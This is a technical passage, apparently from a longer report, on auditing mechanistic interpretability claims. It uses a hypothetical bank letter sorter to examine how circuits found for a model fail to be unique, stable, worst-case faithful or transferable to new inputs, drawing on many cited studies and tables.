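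The decomposition has one advantage over a list of important heads. Its pieces, together with a small remainder, add up to the model's actual weights on every input, so only the prediction of which pieces matter can go wrong when the inputs change. If the function marks an idle piece as important, the explanation is just longer than necessary, but if it marks a necessary piece as unimportant, the explanation is wrong. An auditor who has the input can detect this second error by ablating the supposedly unimportant pieces in various combinations and comparing the outputs. The bank's auditor could do this for a sample of Polish letters, but would still have to trust the function's prediction for letters that nobody has collected.

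## Different subsets that explain the same behaviour

Even if the developer chose sensible replacement values and no other heads compensated for the loss, the ablation would show only that the eight heads matter. To support the argument's third premise, that the evidence singles out this set, it would also have to show that a different eight heads would have failed the same test.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could determine its value. Two numbers are not identifiable if all we know is that they add up to 10. An explanation of a network is identifiable if the evidence would have been different had another subset been the true explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks small enough to check every candidate. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each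 and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Many different parts of the network computed the function perfectly on their own, and a single part often had several valid interpretations.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in GPT-2 small. They searched for a circuit for the IOI task, then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first circuit. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, or 4.1% of the distinct connections across both.

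Each circuit chose the right name every time with all other connections zeroed. Removing either one from the full model cut accuracy to about 46%, roughly what guessing would give. Both passed the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity, so an auditor who saw only one would have had no reason to doubt it. Chen and colleagues then found 20 good circuits. They also found one with three connections, and could still find good circuits after removing any of the three.

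The evidence doesn't fully support Chen and colleagues' conclusion that several mechanisms coexist in normal operation. Their search optimised about 32,000 on-off choices to find circuits that work in isolation, and a circuit that can do the task alone may not be one that the intact model uses. But this doubt applies equally to both circuits, so it doesn't help an auditor choose between them.

A single reported group of components can also contain rival explanations. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters questions such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from a simpler question, such as who the main character is, usually changed the answer to that of the simpler question, for example from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096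 subsets of the 12 neurons. In one model, four neurons were enough to change the *Lion King* answer. In 17 of the 28 cases where the full group changed the preferred answer, there were two subsets with no neurons in common that each changed it too.

Such alternatives were more common when the logit difference between the model's two answers was small. They existed in 13 of 15 such cases and in 4 of 13 with a larger difference, though Yavuz chose the cutoff after seeing some of the results. If the same holds for the letter sorter, many different groups of heads could change which queue a borderline letter goes to, so such a change would be weak evidence for any particular group.

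### Seventy-five circuits for one task

Circuits that look different may still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words and the first five again, and should then produce the target. Because the rule doesn't depend on which words are used, the researchers could vary how common the words were without changing the task.

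The study sorted words into four bands by their frequency in the training data and added a control condition that drew on all four. For each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, it used three datasets per condition and ran an automated search on each, which gave 75 circuits. The search deleted a connection whenever resampling it barely changed the output.

The circuits seemed specialised in structure alone, since those from the same band overlapped slightly more than those from different bands. To test whether the differences mattered, Makou and colleagues started with the connections common to all five conditions and added those the search had selected in only one. They then measured how much accuracy rose in that condition and in the others.

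| Model | Overlap within a band | Overlap between bands | Gain in the same condition (points) | Gain in other conditions (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.795 | 0.763 | 12.2 | 9.9 |
| 160M | 0.589 | 0.557 | 30.4 | 28.2 |
| 410M | 0.446 | 0.430 | 45.0 | 43.4 |
| 1B | 0.478 | 0.465 | 51.3 | 48.5 |
| 1.4B | 0.385 | 0.366 | 75.6 | 73.3 |

Connections that seemed specific to rare words helped almost as much with common ones. The connections shared by all five conditions were not enough by themselves, and in the largest model they reached only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections found in at least three conditions closed at least 99% of the remaining gap in every model with more than 70 million parameters.

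Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three runs, yet a circuit from one run did about as well on another run's test data as on its own. Makou and colleagues conclude that the search draws from a pool of interchangeable circuits. They don't claim to have shown that the model contains several independent pathways.

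In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands scored 92.1% on the two more common ones, compared with 71.7% in the other direction. The researchers attribute this difference to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. On a second task, subject-verb agreement, the pattern reversed in four of the five models. Even so, an auditor should not assume that a circuit found with common names is complete for rare ones.

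### Whether the tests could have found a difference

A finding of no difference means little if the tests couldn't have detected one. Makou and colleagues therefore trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether to copy a word from the prompt or to answer from a memorised table. Seven models learned both rules. In six of these, separate ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and that answering from the table depended on MLP layers.

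On these six models, the circuits that the same procedure found in repeated runs on one rule had an average overlap of 0.79, while circuits for different rules had an overlap of 0.21. Connections specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

The procedure can therefore detect two separate mechanisms, but it could miss a small amount of specialisation, because the smallest advantage it could reliably detect on a circuit's own band was 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. The gains in the table differ by 1.6 to 2.8 points. The researchers attribute this mainly to resampling, because the difference almost vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation left the three larger models close to zero accuracy, so an advantage could hardly show in them. Under mean ablation, the differences in those models were 5 to 7 points but not statistically significant.

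The search also kept or deleted each connection at all text positions at once, so it would have missed two bands that used the same connection in different places. In the bank's case, the model might process a name in the signature and a name in the first line through the same connections, but at different positions. The evidence comes from one model family and two narrow tasks, and the researchers ran only the main comparisons on the second task.

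Their work also shows how much a coarse evaluation can overstate a circuit's accuracy. When they kept whole components active instead of only the selected connections, the accuracy of the connections common to all conditions rose by 22 points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. The bank's developer reports whole heads, so testing whole heads is appropriate. If the report also included a diagram of how those heads are connected, the same score would be weak evidence that the diagram was right.

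### How much circuits change between runs

Some variation between circuits is sampling noise, which more data would reduce, but non-identifiability would remain even with unlimited data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) make this distinction in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* and measure the variation, but they don't determine how much comes from each source. They used three models with up to about 1 billion parameters. The average overlap between circuits was 0.56 when they redrew the discovery data 100 times with replacement, 0.79 with new datasets of the same kind, and 0.80 with rephrased prompts. Circuits were less stable in the larger models than in GPT-2 small.

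The choice of settings could matter more than the data. On the Greater-Than task, changing how one method averaged its scores and which replacement values it used turned a circuit of 28 connections into one of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections, an overlap of 0.086. Yet they were almost equally faithful, each disagreeing with the full model on about a fifth of the inputs.

Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its average overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 redrawn datasets. That would be a strict standard for a set of eight heads, because two such sets that differ by a single head share seven of the nine heads they contain between them, an overlap of 0.78. The bank's auditor might learn more from a list of how often each head recurs.

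A better scoring method can reduce the noise. One standard method estimates each connection's effect by moving gradually from one input to another, then multiplying the total change in the connection's activation by the output's average sensitivity to it along the way. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves on this with CEAP, which multiplies the change at each step by the sensitivity at that step and adds up the results.

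Suppose an activation rises by 4 in the first half, when each unit adds 1 to the output, and stays constant in the second half, when each further unit would add 3. Its true contribution is 4. The standard method multiplies the total rise by the average effect per unit, which gives 4 × 2 = 8. CEAP multiplies within each half and adds the results, which gives (4 × 1) + (0 × 3) = 4. In tests on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, circuits found with CEAP on different samples overlapped at least as much as those found with the standard method, and often more. *Certified Circuits*, also from 2026, aims to guarantee that circuits remain stable when the data used to find them change.

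CEAP doesn't remove the variation caused by wording. When Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each sentence in the subject-verb task, the circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with almost no overlap between the groups. Training models with most weights set to zero didn't clearly help. The researchers conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since nobody can list every way to phrase the task. The figure of 0.80 for rephrased prompts may be higher partly because it excludes the subject-verb task. Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the templates use different mechanisms, as the copying experiments showed. But Wu and colleagues do report a case in which a circuit chosen to encourage plural verbs in one sentence encouraged singular verbs in another.

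They consider a third kind of variation mostly harmless. A circuit can be faithful on average and still score very badly on one input, because the score divides by the size of the model's own effect. If the model's effect is 0.001 and the circuit's is 0.021, the circuit is off by a factor of 21, although the outputs differ by only 0.02. An auditor can avoid this problem by also reporting the difference itself.

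### From unstable circuits to conflicting reports

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document their general logic. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) tested whether circuit discovery could supply a consistent statement for such a filing. Mahale ran it on the IOI task in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of published settings, and used fixed rules to turn each circuit into a short statement about its size and the layers it mainly used. Only 7,561 combinations produced a circuit. Two of these combinations picked at random gave different statements 73% of the time. In the most common statement (41% of the total), the circuit mainly used early layers, and in the next most common (28%), it mainly used late layers. Mahale proposes accepting a statement only if a large majority of defensible analyses agree on it. The most lenient version of this rule requires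 at least 80% agreement.

The 73% figure probably overstates the disagreement between analyses that a competent auditor would accept. Some circuits had 10 connections and others 10,000, and the strongest few connections unsurprisingly lie in different layers from the strongest few thousand. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, and only the layers they identified, the disagreement fell to 27%. About a third of the circuits had just 10 connections, and circuits of the least accurate size chose the right name only 51% of the time.

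Still, 27% is a lot for a question as basic as which part of the model to look at. The circuits also tended to fail on different sentences, with almost no agreement beyond chance. Makou and colleagues found interchangeable circuits when they varied the data and kept the method fixed. Mahale's results suggest that circuits found by different methods can't be assumed to be interchangeable, at least on this one model and task.

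### Stating what a causal claim assumes

If several subsets of components fit the evidence, a claim about one of them depends on further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should state these assumptions, and summarise the problem as "Validation is not identification." A high faithfulness score validates a circuit but doesn't rule out a different circuit with the same score. Lin and Liu examined ten well-known interpretability papers, including those that introduced the IOI circuit and automated circuit discovery, and coded each on four points.

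| What Lin and Liu looked for | Result in the ten papers |
|---|---|
| A causal claim in the abstract | Implicit in 8; explicit without a stated basis in 2 |
| The assumptions behind the claim | Dedicated section in 0; partial discussion in 6; none in 4 |
| A test that could prove the claim wrong | Full test in 0; partial in 3; none in 7 |
| A validation score used in place of assumptions | Yes in 5; partly in 3; no in 2 |

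One person coded these papers, which weren't randomly selected. Two coders then examined 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they read only abstracts and basic details, where such a section was unlikely to appear. They also often disagreed about what counted as a partial statement. The proposal therefore matters more than the exact counts. Under it, researchers would say whether a claim is causal, name the method that supports it, list its assumptions, test them or say what would count against them, and explain what follows if they fail.

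Lin and Liu list three assumptions behind activation patching, and the developer makes a version of each in the bank's case. It assumes that the eight heads include every route from the name to the output, that ablating them doesn't activate another route, and that the measured score captures the effect that matters. The third assumption is doubtful because the developer measured only the probability of the hardship queue, and a name could move a letter from fraud to complaints without changing that probability.

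### Is one stable subset enough?

Suppose the auditor finds another eight heads, none of them in the developer's report, that also reproduce the 6-point name effect when everything else is ablated. The developer's heads are still sufficient to produce the effect. The claim that removing them eliminates most of it also holds on the letters tested, because the developer measured the remaining 0.3 points with the other eight heads in place. But since those eight can produce the effect alone, they might do so on other letters even after the developer's heads are removed.

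The rival set weakens the exclusivity claim most, because the evidence of sufficiency is now equally good for both sets and so can't justify the word "only". It doesn't refute the claim either, because the rival heads might not contribute to the behaviour in the intact model. To test the claim, the auditor would still need to hold the developer's eight heads fixed while changing the name.

Auditors could reply that they don't need a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic standard under which an explanation only has to predict the model's behaviour or allow someone to change it. By that standard, a sufficient subset that keeps reappearing would be acceptable.

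This works for some of the bank's questions, such as whether the sorter can recognise missed payments. The auditor could repeat the search on fresh samples of letters, keep the heads that appear in most runs and check that they are sufficient for recognising missed payments. A second set of heads that also did this would do no harm, since the bank wants the sorter to respond to missed payments.

For names, the bank wants to show that something is absent. Suppose one route carries 5.7 of the 6 points and another carries 0.3. A search for the strongest route could return the same eight heads in all 100 runs and miss the weaker route every time, so the auditor could not use this stability as evidence about the remaining 0.3 points.

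## Rare inputs on which the identified subset fails

The developer's figure of 0.3 points is an average, but the argument's fourth premise requires the claim to hold for individual letters too. To test this premise, the auditor has to find the letters on which the claim fails worst and estimate how common such letters are among the untested ones.

### Three circuits and a million pairs

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits did worst, whereas earlier evaluations had mostly used average performance. They tested the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small and the Docstring circuit in a four-layer model. For each task, they drew 1,000 ordinary prompts and 1,000 replacement prompts and paired every ordinary prompt with every replacement, giving a million pairs. For each pair, they ran the circuit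 on the ordinary prompt, resampled activations outside the circuit from the replacement prompt, and calculated the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's.

This pairing was less constrained than in earlier tests of the IOI circuit, which had used replacement prompts with the same place and object, so that only the names differed. In an appendix, the researchers repeated the evaluation with a million pairs matched in the earlier way.

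| Circuit | Pairing | Mean divergence | 99th percentile | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Free | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| IOI | Original | 0.59 | 2.49 | 8.83 |
| Docstring | Free | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Docstring | Original | 1.38 | 4.57 | 9.97 |
| Greater-Than | Free | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Greater-Than | Original | 0.08 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

If the full model assigns probability 1 to its answer, a circuit with divergence d assigns that answer a probability of e^−d. For IOI with free pairing, the mean divergence of 5.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.6%, and the maximum to less than one in two million. With the original pairing, the mean corresponds to 55% and the maximum to about 0.015%. The circuit therefore looks much better on average with the original pairing, but its maximum divergence is 15 times the mean, compared with about three times with free pairing.

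uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend free pairing on the grounds that the published explanation of the IOI circuit involves only names, so a different object or place in the replacement prompt shouldn't matter. That makes it a fair test of the explanation. But unfamiliar replacement values can also disrupt a good circuit, as in the context distortion that Geng and colleagues described, so the results with the original pairing are better evidence that the circuit itself is incomplete.

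### What the worst cases had in common

For Docstring, seven of the ten worst free pairs used the same replacement prompt, a function with a parameter called "file". In all seven, the circuit's top answer was "file", which did not appear in the original prompt. Some components outside the circuit must have carried that name to the output.

The Greater-Than circuit failed more predictably. It did worst on pairs that combined a late start year such as 1694, which leaves only five valid endings, with an early one such as 1601, which leaves nearly every two-digit ending valid. Even in the ten worst pairs, the circuit's top answer matched the model's.

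For IOI, six of the ten worst free pairs involved a kiss or a necklace. So did seven of the ten pairs that the researchers list for the original pairing, and in all ten of those the circuit named the giver instead of the recipient. In one, Jacob gives a necklace after an outing with Stephen, and the model answers "Stephen" while the circuit answers "Jacob". The researchers suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model that are otherwise dormant. The evidence for this is thin, because the dataset has only eight objects and the other four of the worst free pairs involved a basketball. Across all the pairs, "kiss" and "necklace" did have especially high extremes, but the circuit also did badly on some other combinations of object and place.

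Zhang and colleagues have since found better evidence that the object matters by studying prompts that the full model gets wrong. GPT-2 small chose the wrong name on 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts. The hand-made circuit reproduced only 15.2% of those errors under mean ablation, but it agreed with the model on 99.5% of the other prompts. Overall agreement was therefore about 98.8%, and an auditor who saw only that figure would not suspect that the circuit missed most of the errors.

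They then added 63 combinations of head and text position to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell by only 0.41 percentage points. The larger circuit reproduced 137 more errors than the original. When the researchers replaced the information that the added heads took from the object with the corresponding information for "snack", 107 of those answers became correct. The object had affected how the model suppressed the repeated name, an effect missing from the original explanation. They don't know which property of the object was responsible, so the romantic explanation remains a guess.

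The same study covered models with up to 8 billion parameters. On multiple-choice science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in a 2-billion-parameter model reproduced 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. Errors made up 38% of the discovery data, so their rarity can't fully explain this gap. The model made many of these errors by a narrow margin, which a small disturbance can reverse. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a circuit with 2% of the connections reproduced 80.0% of correct answers and 54.9% of errors, but only 46.7% of the correct answers with margins as narrow as those of the errors. On IOI, the circuits still did worse on errors after the researchers matched the margins. These experiments compare two groups of prompts and don't search for the single worst prompt, so they only partly extend the 2024 study to larger models.

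A single bad input doesn't prove that a circuit has the wrong mechanism. Wu and colleagues argue that agreement on one input gives very little information about whether the circuit and the model use similar algorithms. Adding connections can make a circuit less accurate on one input while bringing its overall behaviour closer to the model's. Researchers therefore have good reason to use averages when they compare algorithms, but averages are not enough to support the bank's claim, which covers every customer.

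### How many inputs bound a percentile

An auditor can't find the true maximum by sampling, but can bound a high percentile. *Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) had already used sorted losses this way for predictive models in general. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso worked out how many samples are needed to evaluate a circuit.

Let x_p be the true p-th percentile of the divergence, so that a share p of all inputs falls below it. The auditor wants a number that is probably at least as high as x_p:

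1. Draw n inputs independently and measure the divergence on each.
2. Sort the results from lowest to highest and take the one in position k, where k is (p + ε)n rounded up. The margin ε makes the estimate cautious.
3. This value is too low only if at least k of the n results fell below x_p.
4. Each result falls below x_p with probability p, so the number that do so, Y, follows a binomial distribution.

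The probability that the bound holds is therefore

Pr(Y ≤ k − 1), where Y ~ Binomial(n, p).

To bound the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005 and 95% confidence, the auditor needs 1,049 samples. The bound is then the sixth-highest result (k = 1,044). About ten of the results should lie above the true 99th percentile, and the bound fails only if five or fewer do, which happens about 5% of the time. For the 99.9th percentile with a margin of 0.0005 and 99.9% confidence, the auditor needs 31,236 samples, and the bound is the 16th-highest result.

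An auditor with less data could use the highest result as the bound instead, though this bound is usually looser. It fails only if all n samples fall below the percentile p, which has probability pⁿ, so 299 samples are enough for the 99th percentile at 95% confidence.

Neither version limits how bad the remaining cases are. If the bank receives 10,000 letters a month, about 100 of them could exceed even a correct bound on the 99th percentile.

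### Why the samples must be independent

Each prompt appears in 1,000 of the million pairs, so the pairs are not independent samples. One odd prompt can produce many bad results, as the function with the "file" parameter did. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating the pairs as 1,000 independent samples, which gives about 93% confidence for the 99th percentile with a margin of 0.005.

The bank's developer wrote 1,000 letters from a few templates. Suppose there were 20 templates and that success or failure depended entirely on the template. The letters would amount to 20 samples, and the highest of the 20 results would have only an 18% chance of reaching the 99th percentile (1 − 0.99²⁰). Letters that the developer used to choose the eight heads shouldn't count either, since those heads may work unusually well on them.

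The samples must also come from the population that the claim covers, so templated letters can only bound a percentile for templated letters.

### A rare group that becomes common

Suppose that the claim about the eight heads fails for 60% of joint letters, which two customers sign together. In these letters, changing a name still changes the queue after the developer has ablated the heads. The group's contribution to the overall failure rate is its share of the letters multiplied by its own failure rate:

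| | Share of joint letters | Failure rate among them | Contribution to the overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test letters | 0.5% | 60% | 0.3 percentage points |
| Letters in use | 20% | 60% | 12 percentage points |

The second row could describe the bank after it buys a mortgage lender with many joint accounts. The sorter treats each letter as before, and only the mix of letters has changed.

The percentile bound would not reveal the failures. A sample of 1,049 test letters would include about five joint letters, of which about three would fail. If no other letters failed, those three would all rank above the sixth-highest result, which the auditor uses as the bound. The bound would be correct for the test letters, but in deployment even the 90th-percentile result would be a failure.

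If the auditor knows the new mix, they can weight each test letter by its group's share in use divided by its share in the test. Here joint letters get a weight of 40 (0.20 / 0.005) and all others about 0.8. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) uses such weights to carry a bound over from one population to another. But large weights magnify sampling error. In *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026), the error term grows in proportion to the largest weight. With three failures among five joint letters, the true failure rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95% (at 95% confidence), so the group could add 3 to 19 points to the overall failure rate in use. Testing 200 joint letters would narrow that to about 11 to 13 points if the group's failure rate stayed at 60%.

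Weighting by group also assumes that the joint letters in the test resemble those the system receives in deployment. If the test contained no Polish letters, weighting could not correct for their absence.

### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Some failures are so rare that a test of ordinary size would probably miss them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate to such failures from behavioural tests alone. For each query, they estimate the probability p that the model gives an undesired response, such as an explanation of how to make a dangerous chemical. They convert this to a score, −log(−log p), and find that the highest scores rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of queries.

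If the top query in 100 has a probability of 0.1% and the top query in 1,000 has a probability of 1%, the line predicts about 4.6% for the top query in 10,000 and 13% for the top query in 100,000. Tests on two Claude models and their base versions used up to 1,000 queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time.

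The method assumes that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also forecasts the worst result on unseen queries, but its test queries and "deployment" queries both came from a random split of one dataset. The bank's auditor could try a similar extrapolation on the name effect that remains after the ablation, but would first have to check that the extremes of that effect follow a line.

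### Proofs that cover a region of inputs

Sampling can put an upper bound on how often a failure occurs, but can rarely prove that it never does. *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization* (2026) illustrates this with a network of simple logical units that accepts three numbers a, b and z only if z = a + b. A slightly larger network can behave identically except that it accepts any b and z when a equals one particular number. If a has 20 binary digits, there are about a million such networks, each wrong on different inputs, so ruling them all out takes at least a million examples.

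A proof can cover every input in a defined set. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved lower bounds on the accuracy of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. Explanations of how the models work were used to shorten the proofs, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds.

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, applied formal verification to circuits in image classifiers. They connected the full network and a copy of the circuit to the same input, then used a verification program to check whether any input within a small distance of a chosen picture could make the outputs differ by more than a set tolerance. Their search started from the full network and removed a component only if the program proved that the outputs would stay within the tolerance. For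 comparison, they ran the same search with a check on sampled inputs instead of a proof, then tested whether the resulting circuits stayed within the tolerance for every input within that distance.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held throughout | Average size, sampled | Average size, proved | Average time for the proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 46.5% | 16.5 filters | 19.2 filters | 50 minutes |
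| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 19.2% | 12.6 neurons | 15.8 neurons | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 28.9 filters | 29.6 filters | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet (runway images) | 9.5% | 5.8 filters | 6.8 filters | 3 minutes |

All the proved circuits held, as the method guarantees. The full network would also pass, so it is more informative that the proved circuits needed only a few extra components. In a separate test, Hadad and colleagues kept the pictures fixed and varied the replacement values. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation held over the whole range of values in only 33% to 63% of cases.

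These networks are small, and Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verification programs are limited on state-of-the-art models. The stability guarantee in *Certified Circuits* doesn't make up for this limitation, because it doesn't bound how much the circuit's output can differ from the model's on an input.

In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified replacement networks for language models, which researchers train to imitate part of a model in a more readable form. They calculated a limit on how far the imitation could depart from the original within a region that covers replacing words with synonyms. In GPT-2, this limit grew in later layers. Direct searches for bad inputs also found growing errors, so loose proofs weren't the only cause. Retraining one replacement network with verification in mind cut the limit by about 90%, but only two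 or three of its 20 most active features provably stayed among the top 20. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the verification programs can't yet handle the whole model.

Even a complete proof of this kind would cover only inputs close to the chosen examples. If the bank's auditor started from the developer's templated English letters, the proof might extend to the same letters with a few words replaced by synonyms, but it would not cover a letter in Polish.

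## Inputs outside the test distribution

For letters in Polish, the developer's argument relies on its fifth premise, that what holds on the test inputs also holds on the inputs in deployment. If the auditor has a sample of Polish letters, they can repeat the ablation on those. They still need the premise for letters nobody has collected, such as those in a language the bank doesn't yet serve. Some researchers have found a subset of components using one population of inputs and tested it on another, and their results give an idea of how risky the premise is.

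### Simplified models on unfamiliar data

A circuit run with the rest of the model ablated is a simplified version of that model. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) warned early on that simplified versions can match a model on familiar data and diverge from it on other data. They simplified single attention heads instead of ablating components. A head compares a query vector from the current position with a key vector from each earlier position, and attends most to the positions whose keys best match the query.

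One study trained a two-layer transformer on strings of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and nesting up to ten deep. It scored the model on closing brackets whose opening partner was at least ten positions back. It then simplified the head in the second layer in three ways: keeping only the few directions along which the keys and queries varied most, replacing each key and query with the nearest of a set of typical ones, and making the head attend only to its single best match. The first two methods relied on a sample of 1,000 training strings, and the third used no data.

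Reducing the keys and queries to four dimensions left almost every prediction unchanged on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the full model was still nearly always right, but the simplified version's predictions differed considerably. On strings nested more than ten deep, the full model was right about 75% of the time, and an eight-dimensional version did badly at depths 11 and 12, which the full model could handle. The best-match version agreed closely with the full model on every test set except the deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate.

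Friedman and colleagues think the reduced versions kept coarse information, such as whether a bracket's depth was odd or even, and lost finer distinctions that matter mainly on harder strings. A feature can account for little of the variation in the training data and still be essential on new data. They compare this with research on the retina, where experiments with bars and grids missed neurons that respond only when an object moves differently from its background.

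Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in a four-layer model trained on Java functions. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the model had to repeat a word from earlier in the function. Simplifying one particular head cut agreement on such words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in the other languages. But more deeply nested Java made no clear difference, so not every change of input matters. These were small models, and the researchers simplified one component at a time.

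Most of the stand-ins understated how well the model would generalise. Whether this error is safe depends on which behaviour generalises. Suppose the eight heads alone reproduce the 6-point name effect on English letters but only 1 point of it on Polish letters. An auditor who trusted the eight heads as a stand-in would conclude that names hardly affect the sorting of Polish letters. The full sorter might still shift by 6 points, because it also uses signals it did not need for the English letters. The bank would then miss the effect it wanted to rule out. If the behaviour were desirable, such as recognising missed payments, the same error could lead the auditor to reject a sorter that works well.

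### Testing circuits on other versions of a task

Rai and colleagues ran the most systematic test of transfer between populations. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks and ran them on GPT-2 small, one model with 7 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. In some IOI variants, for example, they added a third person, put the sentence in the passive, or replaced the names with labels such as "Person X". Each variant had 600 prompts for finding a circuit and 200 for testing it. Every circuit contained 5% of the model's connections, chosen by estimated importance.

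They compared variants in pairs that differed in one respect. To test transfer from variant A to variant B, they ran both variants' circuits on B's test prompts and calculated

shortfall = faithfulness of B's own circuit − faithfulness of A's circuit.

Some shortfall could arise by chance, because each score was estimated from only 200 prompts. To set a noise floor for each variant, the researchers drew two random samples with replacement from its test prompts and recorded the difference between its own circuit's scores on the two samples. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the 95th percentile of the differences as the floor. A transfer failed if its shortfall exceeded the larger of the two variants' floors. They excluded one pair with a floor of about 1.22 because no plausible shortfall could have exceeded it. Among the rest, the median floor was 0.056 and the highest was 0.219.

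| Task | Pairs that transferred both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding an object in a list of boxes | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

If each direction is counted separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. An auditor shouldn't treat this as a general success rate, because about three-quarters of the pairs come from the box task and many of them share a circuit.

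The box task also shows how abruptly transfer can fail. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the position in the list of the object they asked about:

| Position of the object | Faithfulness of the circuit found on position 1 | Faithfulness of the circuit found on position 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 2 | 0.89 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
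| 6 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| 7 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| 8 | 0.27 | 0.93 |

The first circuit scored 0.80 on position 1, according to the full results, and 0.27 on position 8. The paper's main text gives the position 1 score as 0.93, which is actually the other circuit's score on position 8. The first circuit therefore scored 0.66 lower than the other on position 8. An auditor who had tested the first circuit only on positions 1 to 7 would have seen a gentle decline and would probably have expected a score above 0.6 on position 8.

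Seven pairs failed in both directions, meaning neither circuit could replace the other. Three of these pairs involved the last position in the box task. Another three, one in each model, came from replacing names with labels in IOI. In GPT-2 small, the circuit found on names scored 0.56 on labels, while the circuit found on labels scored 0.83. The bank might see a comparable change if some customers signed with initials or an account number.

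### What counts as a failed transfer

The test for failure is strict in one respect, because even a small shortfall counts as a failure if it exceeds the noise floor. In the 8-billion-parameter model, a circuit found on IOI prompts with three people scored 0.91 on prompts with an extra sentence, while the best available comparison scored 0.98. This counts as a failure, though many auditors would accept 0.91.

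Rai and colleagues' rule is lenient because it counts only a shortfall as a failure. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the circuit found on lists of eight objects scored 1.98 on lists of two, meaning it produced almost twice the full model's effect. The rule treats this as a successful transfer because the two-object circuit scored only 1.11, but an auditor who wants a faithful copy of the model would not.

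The noise floor also accounts only for variation from the choice of test prompts. Repeated searches on the same kind of input can return different circuits, but the researchers found only one circuit per variant. A second search might have produced a circuit that transferred where the first one failed, or the reverse. This doubt applies most to the 86 one-way results, and Rai and colleagues claim different mechanisms only for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

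The bank's auditor would also need a different test, because faithfulness measures what a circuit can do alone, while the developer claims that removing the eight heads removes the name effect. These can come apart on Polish letters:

| How the sorter handles Polish names | Name effect with only the eight heads intact | Name effect with the eight heads ablated |
|---|---|---|
| Through the same eight heads | 6 points | 0 points |
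| Through the eight heads and two others, all of them necessary | 0 points | 0 points |
| Through the eight heads or another group, either of them enough | 6 points | 6 points |

The claim about removal holds in the second row, although the circuit fails to transfer, and is false in the third row, where the circuit transfers perfectly. A high faithfulness score on Polish letters would therefore not be enough to answer the bank's question, and the auditor would also have to ablate the eight heads on those letters.

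### Circuits found on mixed data

An obvious response to poor transfer is to search for the circuit on a broader mixture of inputs. Rai and colleagues tested this by mixing prompts from two different tasks in equal parts and searching for a single circuit. In the 8-billion-parameter model, they obtained these scores for addition and the box task:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on the box task |
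|---|---|---|
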